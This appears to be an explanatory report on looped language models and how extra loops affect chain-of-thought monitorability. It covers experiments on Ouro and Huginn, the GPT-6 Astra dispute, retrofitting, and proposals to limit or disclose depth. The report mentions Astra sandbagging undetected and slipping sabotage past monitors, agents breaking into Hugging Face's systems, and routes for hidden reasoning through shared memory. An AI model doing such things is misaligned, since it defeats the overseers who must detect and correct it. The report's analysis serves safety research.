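Neither lower accuracy nor shorter reasoning explains the effect of extra loops on the score well. Across the 32 combinations of task, model and concealment instruction, changes in the score did not correlate significantly with changes in accuracy or in the length of the reasoning. On logic, for instance, the smaller model wrote slightly more at eight loops than at four.

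The models did write about the guess differently with more loops. In one puzzle, Ouro had to match five philosophy chapters to five students. At four loops, it referred to the user's guess 22 times and wrote openly about how to reach that answer without seeming to rely on it. At six loops, it referred to the guess six times, as a check on its own working. At eight loops, it gave the same answer and never mentioned the guess.

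The six-loop response matters for interpreting the scores because the monitor gives credit only when the reasoning attributes the answer to the guess. A model that mentions the guess but treats it as a check can therefore lose marks, even though a person reading such a response would at least know that the guess was involved. Some of the evidence also remained in the final answer. When the monitor could read that as well as the chain of thought, the smaller model's eight-loop score on logic was 59.7% instead of 41.8%.

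Depth alone doesn't account for the results. Ouro-1.4B with eight loops and Ouro-2.6B with four both have an effective depth of 192 layers and, by Redwood's approximation, an opaque serial depth of 14,400, which is under 17,000. Yet they scored 41.8% and 73.6% on logic, respectively. The difference in model size may explain some of the gap. The larger model was also running at its default setting, while the smaller one was looping twice as often as its developers intended, which may have contributed to the drop as much as depth itself did.

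Wang and colleagues also compared a different looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth, and found that it was not systematically harder to monitor. Its average score without a concealment instruction was 81%, while the ordinary models scored between 66% and 77%. When told to conceal its reasons, it scored 79%, close to the best of the others. The models had different developers and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of looping. Nanbeige also runs its 22 layers only twice, which gives it 44 effective layers, fewer than one of the ordinary models has. The results suggest that looping does not make a model harder to monitor when its total depth is normal, but they provide little evidence about models that loop many times.

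The evidence for a decline therefore comes from two small models in one family. Some of the task sets are also small. Logic had only 50 questions, and the scores count only those on which the guess improved the model's accuracy at every loop count. The researchers had to leave out coding and agent tasks because current open looped models are too weak for them. A third looped model, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn, rarely used the hints. The experiment gives some reason to retest a model's monitorability whenever someone changes its loop count, but it doesn't establish how a large looped model would behave.

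### Fewer harmful answers with more loops

More loops improved Ouro's safety by a different measure. Zhu and colleagues gave the models 330 harmful requests from a standard test, and GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Both models gave fewer harmful responses as the loop count rose from one to eight. At four loops, the smaller reasoning model received the worst rating on about three responses (0.9%) and the larger on about one (0.3%).

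Zhu and colleagues think extra loops help the model recognise what someone is asking for. They compared the smaller model's hidden states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, all beginning with "How to". The two groups moved further apart with more loops, and most of the unsafe responses came from questions near the boundary between them. Since Ouro's general performance declines beyond four loops, some of the later safety improvement could also come from weaker answers.

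This result is consistent with the fall in monitorability because the harmful-request test measures whether a model helps with something it should refuse, while Wang and colleagues measured whether its reasoning reveals what influenced an answer. Ouro could improve on one and get worse on the other at the same loop count. A host that added loops to get more refusals might find it harder to tell what influenced the answers the model did give.

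### Reading the intermediate loops

If a looped model moves some of its reasoning into its loops, a monitor could try to read the loops. This is easier with Ouro than with most models because its training scored next-token predictions after every loop, not just the last. The output layer can therefore turn the hidden state after any loop into a readable guess at the next token. Anyone who runs the model can record these guesses.

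Zhu and colleagues tested whether Ouro's loops affect its answers. They gave Ouro pairs of questions from the website Quora and asked whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing. They also trained probes, which are simple programs, to predict a model's answer from its hidden states. With an ordinary reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the model had written its reasoning, which suggests the written reasoning did little to change the answer. With Ouro, a probe on the hidden state at the end of one loop could not reliably predict the answer after the next loop.

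Ouro's answers often changed between the early loops. Out of 1,000 question pairs, the second and third loops gave the same answer on 551, and the second and fourth on only 361. From the fourth loop onward, successive loops almost always agreed. Zhu and colleagues take the early changes as a sign that Ouro's hidden states faithfully record its reasoning, because the model uses later loops to revise its answer rather than to justify one it has already settled on.

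This means the intermediate loops contain information worth reading for a monitor, but an early reading can be badly wrong about the model's final answer. On a yes-or-no question, random guessing would match the final answer about half the time, but the second loop matched the fourth on only 36% of pairs.

That is a problem for another of their proposals, which is that a host could check a draft from an early loop for safety and stop the response before the user sees any of it. They justify this by saying that the early predictions are closely aligned with the final ones, but the Quora results suggest otherwise, at least for ambiguous questions. Checking the last loop's prediction would avoid the problem, but would differ little from checking the token the model was about to write.

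An intermediate guess also leaves out most of what the model passes to the next loop. If Ouro's most likely next word after the second loop is "yes", the third loop receives the 2,048 numbers of each hidden state, not the word itself. Those numbers may contain the reason for the "yes" as well as several half-finished lines of reasoning.

Under Redwood's rule, a loop doesn't count as a readable point, because later loops use the whole hidden state and training adjusts that state directly to make it more useful to them. Someone could argue that each loop should count because training pushed it to predict human text, which would make the opaque depth of a looped model no greater than that of a single pass. The stricter view seems right for monitoring, because a reader who knows the most likely word at each loop still doesn't know what made the model change from one word to another.

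Other methods try to translate hidden states into sentences. Redwood thinks this work is worthwhile but not ready to replace reading the chain of thought. It also expects hidden states to become harder to interpret as models do more of their reasoning there, because nothing requires that reasoning to resemble human language. The probes on Ouro don't settle this, since they predicted a yes or no and were not used to recover an argument.

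### When loops share stored state

The depth estimates for Ouro assume that hidden computation stops at each token and that only the written token carries over. Whether this is true depends on what the model keeps in memory between tokens.

As a language model writes, it stores some of the intermediate results for every earlier token in what is called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. When the tenth layer works on a new token, it looks up what the tenth layer stored for earlier tokens. Hidden information can therefore move forward through the text and up through the layers, but it can get back to a lower layer only through a written token. This is why an ordinary model's opaque depth hardly grows with the length of its text.

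A looped model keeps this property if each loop has its own store, so that it reads only what the same loop stored for earlier tokens. But four loops then need four times the memory, which is a good practical reason to keep only the last loop's results. In that case, the first loop on a new token reads results that have already been through every loop on the previous token. The model processes them further and stores the last loop's output for the next token to use. Hidden computation can continue this way through a whole response, while the written text could be about something else.

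With four loops, each new token can extend the hidden path by three passes through the stack, from the first loop to the last, which is 72 layers in Ouro-1.4B. After 100 tokens, the longest path could run through about 7,200 layers, even though the loop count is still four. When every loop has its own store, the longest path is 96 layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of sharing the store between loops in Ouro to save memory. They shared it only while the model was writing and kept separate stores for the prompt, where sharing hurt performance. Keeping only the last loop's results cut the memory for stored state to a quarter and had little effect on accuracy, which went from 78.9% to 78.85% on one set of mathematics problems and from 82.4% to 80.4% on a harder set. Keeping only the first loop's results reduced accuracy on the easier set to 18.7%. Keeping the last loop's results lets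 hidden depth grow, because they feed back into the first loop, whereas keeping only the first loop's results prevents this.

These figures show that Ouro can work with a shared store, but not that it uses one for hidden reasoning. It wasn't trained to pass unfinished work from the last loop of one token to the first loop of the next. A model trained with a shared store could learn to do so. The Huginn paper describes a related scheme, in which later loops overwrite what earlier loops have stored, and notes that this makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

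A limit on the loop count therefore doesn't always limit opaque serial depth. Statements about closed models have the same ambiguity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the computation graph in its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood Research points out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, if those were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. It is also unclear from his statement whether the figure covers one token or a whole response, and outsiders can't check.

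Anyone can read an open-weight model's published code to see how its loops store their results, but a particular host may be running a modified version. Zhu and colleagues switched Ouro to a shared store without retraining it, and a host could do the same.

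## Who can change inference-time depth

Whoever controls the software that runs a looped model can change its depth, because depth is a setting. For a closed model, that is the developer or a partner under contract, and for an open-weight model, it is anyone with the hardware to run it.

The developer of an open-weight model still has a lot of influence, because training determines which depths are useful. The developer chooses the number of layers, which of them repeat, and how many times they repeat during training. Someone who downloads the weights can set the loop count to 50, but a model trained with only four loops may then write worse text.

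### What each party can set

Many AI services let users choose an effort level, such as low, medium or high. This option usually sets reasoning length, not depth. In September 2026 Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, discussed charts that plot GPT-6 Astra's benchmark scores at several effort levels against the number of tokens the model wrote. A developer could make the same option raise the loop count too, but customers would find it hard to detect this.

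| Arrangement | Who can change the depth | What a user can usually set | Who can check the depth in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | The developer | Reasoning length | The developer |
| Closed service with fine-tuning | The developer | Reasoning length, plus the examples for fine-tuning | The developer |
| Closed weights on other machines | The developer, and the operator if the software and contract allow it | Whatever the operator offers | The developer, and the operator if the software shows it |
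| Open weights through a host | The host | Reasoning length, and depth if the host offers it | The host, and to some extent any customer who also runs the model |
| Open weights on one's own hardware | Whoever runs the model | Everything | Whoever runs the model |

Fine-tuning a closed model gives the customer no control over depth. The customer's examples change the weights, but the developer still decides how many layers the model has and how many times they run.

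A host of an open-weight model could change the loop count without telling anyone. Its customers can check by running the same weights themselves and comparing the answers, which customers of a closed service can't do. They would need to compare answers to many questions, because a model's answers vary slightly between runs. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* (2026) describes running Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-27B twice, with the same settings, on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The model changed its answer on 233, about 2%, so a customer could easily miss a change in depth that had a similarly small effect.

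### GPT-6 Astra

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, also called looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the reporting was confused and that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*).

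Raschka thinks Astra probably uses loops, but he treats the report as unconfirmed because an ordinary model with twice as many layers as GPT-4 would also fit Pachocki's statement. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (OpenAI has never published the number), Astra could have 200 separate layers, or 50 layers that each run four times. If the model were open-weight, anyone could check by reading its code.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may largely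 be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

Most of this evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and it may well be, but a model could also get fewer flags because it reveals less in its reasoning.

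People disagree about why monitorability fell. Pachocki said it was trending downwards for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture, which he would write about later. Raschka points to the shorter, less informative reasoning described in Astra's system card. More capable models make fewer mistakes, so they need fewer words to answer. For example, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to get similar results, and Raschka doubts that this makes Sol much less interpretable.

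Shorter reasoning doesn't rule out looping as a cause, because extra depth could be one reason a model needs fewer words. According to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, reported that a research model with an adjustable loop count produced shorter chains of thought as the number of loops rose. The company judged them still readable and found no marked worsening in tests for hidden harmful behaviour. In the Ouro experiments, by contrast, monitorability sometimes fell without the reasoning getting shorter.

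If Astra is a looped model, only OpenAI can settle the dispute directly, by running the model at several loop counts and measuring its monitorability at each.

Several of the experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about what other developers might do next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not.

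OpenAI could also increase its models' depth beyond Pachocki's figure. That figure describes its present models and does not cover the range of loop counts, if any, that the company used in training. A developer could train a looped model at many loop counts, release it at a low one and raise the number months later. This would require no new weights, so the developer could keep the model's name and price. Customers might notice slower responses, shorter reasoning or better answers, but ordinary software updates could explain all of these. The developer could also use a higher loop count internally while leaving the public service unchanged.

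Running extra loops is worthwhile only if they help the model and the benefit justifies the extra computing. Outsiders can't test either condition on Astra, but they can on open looped models.

### Open looped models

Huginn is the clearest example of a model that lets whoever runs it choose its depth. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained it and published the weights, as they describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has 3.5 billion weights in eight layers, of which two run at the start, four run in a loop, and two run at the end. During training, the researchers drew the loop count at random, with an average of 32, which gives an effective depth of 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers. They then ran the model at up to 64 loops, or 260 effective layers, without training it further.

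Huginn's training included some loop counts this high. By the formula in the paper, about one in twenty of the counts drawn would have been 64 or more. The researchers also designed the model to cope with a varying number of loops. It starts each sequence of loops from random numbers and receives the processed prompt again on every loop. Because the number of loops kept changing, training favoured a process that settles on an answer from any starting point over one that depends on a fixed sequence of steps.

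In an earlier training run, Huginn learned to ignore the result of the previous pass, and its predictions were equally good with one loop or 32. Anyone could have raised that model's loop count, but doing so would have used more electricity without improving its predictions.

In the successful version, the benefit of more loops depends on the task. With one loop, Huginn solved none of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. With 32 loops, it solved 34.8% under strict marking and 42.1% under more lenient marking. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense sentence completion, its score was close to its best after eight loops. On a set of difficult science questions, it stopped improving at 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, but kept improving up to 32 when the prompt contained 25 or more.

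The software can also vary the number of passes through the loop from token to token. Geiping and colleagues stopped the loop when another pass hardly changed the model's predictions. With this rule, Huginn used 3.5 more passes on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. Whoever runs the model decides how small the change in predictions must be to stop the loop, so they can alter the model's depth without changing the maximum number of passes.

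Ouro is less flexible because its developers trained it to run four loops. It has a component that can choose an earlier loop's output, but Raschka notes that the released code still runs every loop first, so in practice it runs four unless someone changes the default. Researchers who tested Ouro's safety and monitorability ran it with up to eight. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs two loops by default. Its developers found that a third could improve it slightly, but not enough to justify the extra computation and less stable training.

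Larger open looped models have begun to appear. In November 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26.4 billion weights in 24 layers. The first six and last six layers run once, and the middle twelve run three times, for an effective depth of 48.

The company also tested a separate research version with a variable loop count. As the count rose from one to three, the time horizon of the problems it could solve without writing out its reasoning increased from 16 to 37 seconds. On a test of sequential logic, it kept improving up to ten loops, though it was trained on at most five. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* cautions that independent tests have not yet confirmed the company's benchmark results. The gains at ten loops came from the research version, so they don't show that the released model would benefit from a fourth loop.

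### Adding loops to a finished model

Even if a developer releases an open-weight model without loops, other people can add them, so the developer can't keep the model at a fixed depth. Adding loops to a trained model is called retrofitting. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) retrofitted three small models from other developers: TinyLlama, the Allen Institute's OLMo-2 and Meta's Llama-3.2. The retrofitted OLMo-2 is called Rec-OLMo.

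Researchers converted TinyLlama into a looped model by keeping its first four layers as the opening and its last four as the ending. They turned eight of the later layers into the loop and discarded the remaining six. They then added a small component that combines the processed prompt with the output of the previous pass, and trained the model while gradually increasing the average loop count. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) used the published OLMo-2 and Llama-3.2 conversions and describes their loop count as configurable at inference time.

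In one experiment, the researchers trained the converted TinyLlama on 52 billion tokens, first on general web text to repair the damage from removing layers, and then on a mixture that included mathematics. It scored 26.5% on GSM8K with one loop and 51.2% with 32. The original TinyLlama scored 45.2% after training on the same data, so the converted model with 32 loops beat it by only 6 points. The rest of the 25-point gain from looping made up for the converted model's poor score with one loop.

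Other methods need less training. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports converting Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B-Base to three loops with less than 1% of the computing used to train the original. When the researchers simply repeated the layers and continued training, the second and third passes made slightly worse predictions than the first. When they also mixed the original input back in before each later pass, in a proportion the model learned, the later passes made slightly better predictions than the first.

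Developers can also add loops without changing the original weights. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B in which only about 6 million new weights are trained. *RecurTrace* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds loops to Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights by repeating three of the middle layers. The new parts increase the number of weights by at most about 2.2%, and at one loop the model behaves exactly like the original. Someone could share an addition that small as a separate file for others to attach to their own copy of the model.

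Developers are also retrofitting much larger models. According to kv.by's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*, the Chinese company Z.ai made GLM-5.4 by training its finished 750-billion-weight model, GLM-5, to run a block of 28 layers twice. Z.ai had found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary ones with the same computing budget. In its test on a 30-billion-weight version, the conversion noticeably improved quality and added about 10% to the cost of training. Most outsiders could not afford even a small percentage of the cost of training a model as large as GLM-5. GLM-5.4 had not been independently tested when kv.by described it.

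The easiest way to make a model deeper is to repeat layers without training. Digisensus tried this on Qwen3.8-27B and a related 125-billion-weight model by changing the code of vLLM. They tested dozens of settings on the smaller model and 34 on the larger. None improved accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, by more than chance could explain, and several made the smaller model worse. The method had previously added 2.6 percentage points to the score of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, but at most 1.1 points to that of a 30-billion-weight one. Anyone who can edit the software that runs a released model can therefore add depth, but improving the model will probably take some training.

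### Whether more loops make a model better

The most extensive comparison of looped models suggests that extra loops often do little. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined eight models: Huginn, Rec-OLMo, Parcae, four versions of Ouro, and LoopUS, a retrofitted Qwen3-1.7B that can run up to 20 loops. After each loop, they recorded the token the model considered most likely to come next. In six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of answer tokens settled on the final choice in the first loop.

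The other two were LoopUS and Huginn. LoopUS settled only 33% of tokens in the first pass but 96% by the second. It has a component that signals when to stop, but the signal came an average of 16.6 passes after the token had settled. Huginn also settled 33% in the first pass but took 8 to 11 passes to reach 90%.

The researchers then measured how accurately each pass predicted the next token of the prompt, for which they knew the correct answer. They ran Ouro for six loops, two more than in training. Ouro's two base models, which had no extra training in reasoning, did best at three or four loops. By the sixth, the accuracy of the smaller one had fallen from 60.5% to 58.0%. Rec-OLMo and Parcae gained 2 to 4 percentage points in the first few passes and then levelled off. Only Huginn improved steadily, from 45.4% to 62.0%, and nearly all of the gain came in the first 8 to 10 passes.

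The reasoning versions of Ouro did best after one or two loops on most of the datasets and got worse with more. In the smaller model, later loops made correct first guesses wrong more often (9.1%) than they fixed wrong ones (7.0%). These results don't show that people should run the models with one loop, because the study measured how well they predict the text of a question, not how well they solve it. Training a model to write solutions may have made it worse at predicting questions. The study also ran Huginn for only 16 loops, half its training average, so it didn't test whether Huginn benefits from 64.

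Loops may still be useful even though most tokens settle early. Many tokens are easy to predict from the words before them, but a single change at an important point can alter the rest of an answer. Olszowiec and colleagues also let each model write its answer with all of its loops before they examined the individual passes, so the first pass was predicting the next token of a text that later passes had helped to write. A model that ran only one loop for the whole answer might have written something different. The converted TinyLlama, made in the same way as Rec-OLMo, got nearly twice as many GSM8K problems right with 32 loops as with one.

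Running too many loops can erase the accuracy gained from running a few. Wang, Feng and colleagues tested a looped Qwen3-1.7B on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. When every question got the same number of loops, accuracy was 50.0% with one loop, 54.7% with two, 53.6% with eight and 47.5% with sixteen. They then trained a component to set the number of loops for each question, which raised accuracy to 56.9% with an average of about two loops. Someone who wanted a more capable model would have gained more by adjusting the depth for each question than by raising it for all of them.

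Extra loops are also a poor replacement for written reasoning in the models tested so far. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on GSM8K while discouraging it from writing out its steps and giving it more loops instead. Huginn was much less accurate than when it wrote the steps out. The paper found little evidence of a structured chain of thought inside the loops, but could not rule one out.

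These results make it less likely that someone could turn a current open model into a much stronger hidden reasoner just by raising the loop count. They are less reassuring about a developer that trains a large model to use many loops from the start. Huginn learned to use dozens of loops on some tasks after training on 800 billion tokens, a small amount by current standards.

### Computing costs and serving software

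Each extra loop adds time because it can't start until the previous one has finished. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that memory can also be a problem, since keeping a separate store for each loop can make a model with many loops impractical on a laptop or phone, even if its weights fit easily.

Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn, a small looped model, took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights. A host that charges by the token would have to pay for extra loops but would have no more tokens to bill for. It would need to raise its prices, accept a lower profit or hope that the model wrote shorter answers. Hosts and closed developers therefore have a reason not to raise the loop count unless doing so clearly improves the results.

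Huginn can save memory by sharing stored results between loops. Its score on a conversation test did not fall when the researchers stored results for only four loops at a time.

A low loop count can save training compute if the developer designs the model around it. Raschka describes *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that ran the middle half of a model's layers twice but made the layers narrower to keep computation per token about the same. The researchers estimated that this design needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same quality as an ordinary model. This gives developers a good reason to use two passes, but it doesn't show that they would benefit from dozens.

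Standard serving tools also make it awkward to add loops to a model not built for them. In Qwen3.8-27B, 48 of the 64 layers keep a running memory of the text that changes each time the layer runs. Digisensus had to save this memory before the loop and restore it before each extra pass, or the model would have processed the same token several times. Olszowiec and colleagues had to run prompts one at a time because of how some of their looped models stored results. That is workable for a researcher, but a host with thousands of customers needs to process many requests together.

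Developers can make this much easier by building the loops into the model they release. Thinking Machines demonstrated Inkling 2 Mini running offline on a MacBook Pro, where it wrote a working flight simulator in a few minutes. Its weights are about 20 gigabytes, and the company recommends a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory.

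## Restricting how models are built to reason

Extra depth gives a model room to reason without writing anything down, so one way to keep reasoning readable is to limit the depth that developers build into their models. Developers could agree on a limit among themselves, or governments could impose one. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

- Readable reasoning is worth some lost capability.
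- Enough developers will keep to the restriction.
- Outsiders can check whether they do.
- The restriction still works after a developer releases the model.

### What readable reasoning is worth

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what the agents had done and why. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls monitoring the chain of thought OpenAI's "primary bet" for testing whether the good behaviour a model learns in training carries over to new situations.

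*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning monitorable. Nobody knows how large it is, because nobody has shown that a model reasoning mainly in hidden states can beat the best models that reason in text. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a blog post about the same research, describes an informal survey of people working in technical AI safety. The median guess was that hidden reasoning would be ten times as efficient as readable reasoning by the time AI reached general human-level ability, but answers varied enormously. The post suggests that developers will probably abandon readable reasoning if the advantage is more than about threefold.

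Measured gains from looping vary widely. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing, a two- to tenfold advantage. In the SMELT study, looping reduced training computation by 18% or less, an advantage of about 1.2-fold. That design used only two passes, so a limit on depth could still allow it. Most current open looped models gain little after the first few loops. Developers would therefore lose little today under a limit of two or three passes, but they could lose much more if someone learned to train a large model that benefits from dozens.

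A closed developer gets much of the benefit of readable reasoning because it can read the raw text from every request. An open-weight developer gives up as much to keep reasoning readable but never sees what its model writes on other people's machines. It gains only if hosts and deployers prefer models they can monitor. Looping is also especially attractive in a model that people download, because it adds depth without making the weights larger.

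Closed developers have their own reason to hide reasoning. Kahn notes that hidden reasoning makes it harder to distil a model, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. But closed developers can already make distillation harder by withholding the raw chain of thought, without building a deeper model.

Some researchers think chains of thought are too weak a basis for safety to deserve this protection. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in September 2026 that they were always going to be too fragile to be a long-term safeguard, and that coordinating everyone around them was a mistake. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that even if a useful technique will eventually fail, that is no reason to break it early when nothing can replace it.

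There is good evidence that chain-of-thought monitoring is getting weaker. Pachocki gives three reasons, none of which depends on loops. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages in training. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, found that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could also do more without a chain of thought. Some changes in architecture also let models do more without one. The researchers expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

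A limit on depth could therefore slow the decline but not stop it. It would help most with behaviour that takes many dependent steps. It would do little about the hidden influences that Bürger and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model without loops.

A temporary limit could backfire. If it collapsed after a few years, developers might apply huge amounts of computing power to the newly permitted designs, causing a sudden jump in capabilities. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* takes this risk seriously but still leans towards preserving readable reasoning, because a few more years of insight into how AI systems think could be valuable for safety research.

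### The dispute over a norm

When The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used loops, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that, if true, the news might be the worst single development for AI safety to date, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in hidden states.) Adler and Greenblatt both wrote before OpenAI had published its evaluation of the model.

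The main documents on the subject contain no such red line. In a 2025 paper, Korbak, Pachocki and other researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, wrote that developers "might consider whether to proceed" with a new architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought. They added that developers who release such a model should record the decision in its documentation. They also warned that firm commitments to preserve chains of thought in their current form could rule out more effective safety methods.

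The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, published its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* in 2026. The brief recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequential reasoning, until other methods offer similar insight into a model. The forum adds that other considerations may override its recommendations.

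The industry's norm was therefore a preference with no maximum depth. Astra may well comply with it, because if the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as Pachocki says, it probably still has to write down long chains of reasoning. Adler's charge makes more sense as a claim about an unwritten taboo, and the strength of the reaction suggests that many safety researchers believed there was one. But a taboo has no defined limit, so it is unclear whether two loops would be acceptable and twenty would not.

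Much of the disagreement stems from that number. Raschka tried to debunk the alarm by citing Nanbeige4.2-3B, whose two passes make it no deeper than an ordinary 44-layer model. The experts who worried that other developers might go further were thinking of much deeper models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thought a slide towards many loops would be very bad.

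### Whether developers would hold back

Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race to build unmonitorable models, and feared that confused reporting about Astra could start one. Daniel Kokotajlo urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard, which he said would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it does not specify, unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned.

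At a workshop on chain-of-thought monitoring in July 2026, before the news about Astra, some researchers argued for banning recurrent architectures altogether. Such a ban would be hard to word. If it covered only loops, it would forbid a model that runs 22 layers twice but allow one that runs 44 layers once. If it covered every kind of recurrence, it would also ban models that are not especially deep. Redwood Research gives the example of Moonshot's Kimi K3, some of whose layers usually update a running memory one token at a time. Software could calculate the same result mostly in parallel, so these layers raise the model's opaque serial depth only moderately. A limit on opaque serial depth would avoid both problems, but developers would have to agree on a number.

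Delaney and colleagues describe this as a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if developers kept reasoning readable, but each may fear losing customers to competitors that didn't. If the monitorability tax is low, a voluntary agreement could be enough. A higher tax might require national laws, or an international agreement if governments feared that research would move abroad.

Closed developers could more easily reach a voluntary agreement because only a handful of companies train the leading closed models. Many more companies publish weights, and ByteDance, Z.ai and Thinking Machines have already released looped models. John Schulman of Thinking Machines endorsed the 2025 paper as an outside expert, and 16 months later the company released the looped Inkling 2 Mini. The release is compatible with his endorsement because the model's effective depth is only 48 layers, but it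 shows that a developer can support monitorability and still build looped models.

Model weights are also easy to share across borders. A government that limited the depth of its own developers' models would have to decide whether domestic companies could download deeper ones from abroad. If they could, the limit would hurt its own developers, whose customers would use the foreign models instead.

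Developers currently have little to gain from making models much deeper, so restraint is easy. It would be harder to maintain if one of them found a way to gain a large advantage from extra depth.

### Checking a model's depth

Anyone can work out an open-weight model's depth from its published design. Redwood Research has done this for a range of open models, and says that consumer AI models can now calculate a reasonable upper bound on depth from the details of an architecture. For closed models, outsiders have to rely on what the developer says. Redwood would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice as deep as the deepest open model that reasons in text, but it can't check this.

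Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, describes how companies could disclose a model's opaque serial depth without revealing its design. They would use a published method to calculate the depth of both their own models and open-weight models, then report their own models' depth as a multiple of an open model's.

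Suppose a company used Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has a depth of 1,954 by Redwood's method, as its baseline. If the company had a model like Ouro-2.6B, with an estimated depth of 14,400 at four loops, it would report that the model was about seven times as deep as Gemma, or about fifteen times as deep if it ran eight loops. Readers couldn't tell from either figure how many layers the model had or how many times they ran.

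The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. These prototypes may be deeper than anything the company releases, and abandoning a design is cheaper at this stage than after the company has built a product on it.

Independent evaluators would verify the figures but would not have to see the architecture. Redwood Research thinks it could be enough for the evaluators to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. It also wants each company to publish its policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning. The policy would explain how the company identifies such architectures, what evidence would show that one is still monitorable, and how it weighs monitorability against performance.

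Depth measures only how much hidden reasoning a model could do, so the proposal also includes tests of how the model uses that capacity. In one test, researchers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and see whether it can complete the side task without a monitor noticing. They first instruct the model to avoid detection, then train it to evade the monitor. Outside experts would see the full results and run their own experiments.

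Verification through interviews works only if employees feel safe telling outsiders the truth. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. All three had co-written the 2025 paper and had raised concerns that the company might be giving its models a new way to conceal their thinking. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators, so the scheme would probably need written protection for those who do.

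Companies already disclose some of the relevant information, but not consistently. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators, two for the quality of the reasoning and two for how well monitoring works. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four, although each indicator had been reported by at least one leading developer. This suggests that the main obstacle is companies' unwillingness to disclose rather than technical difficulty.

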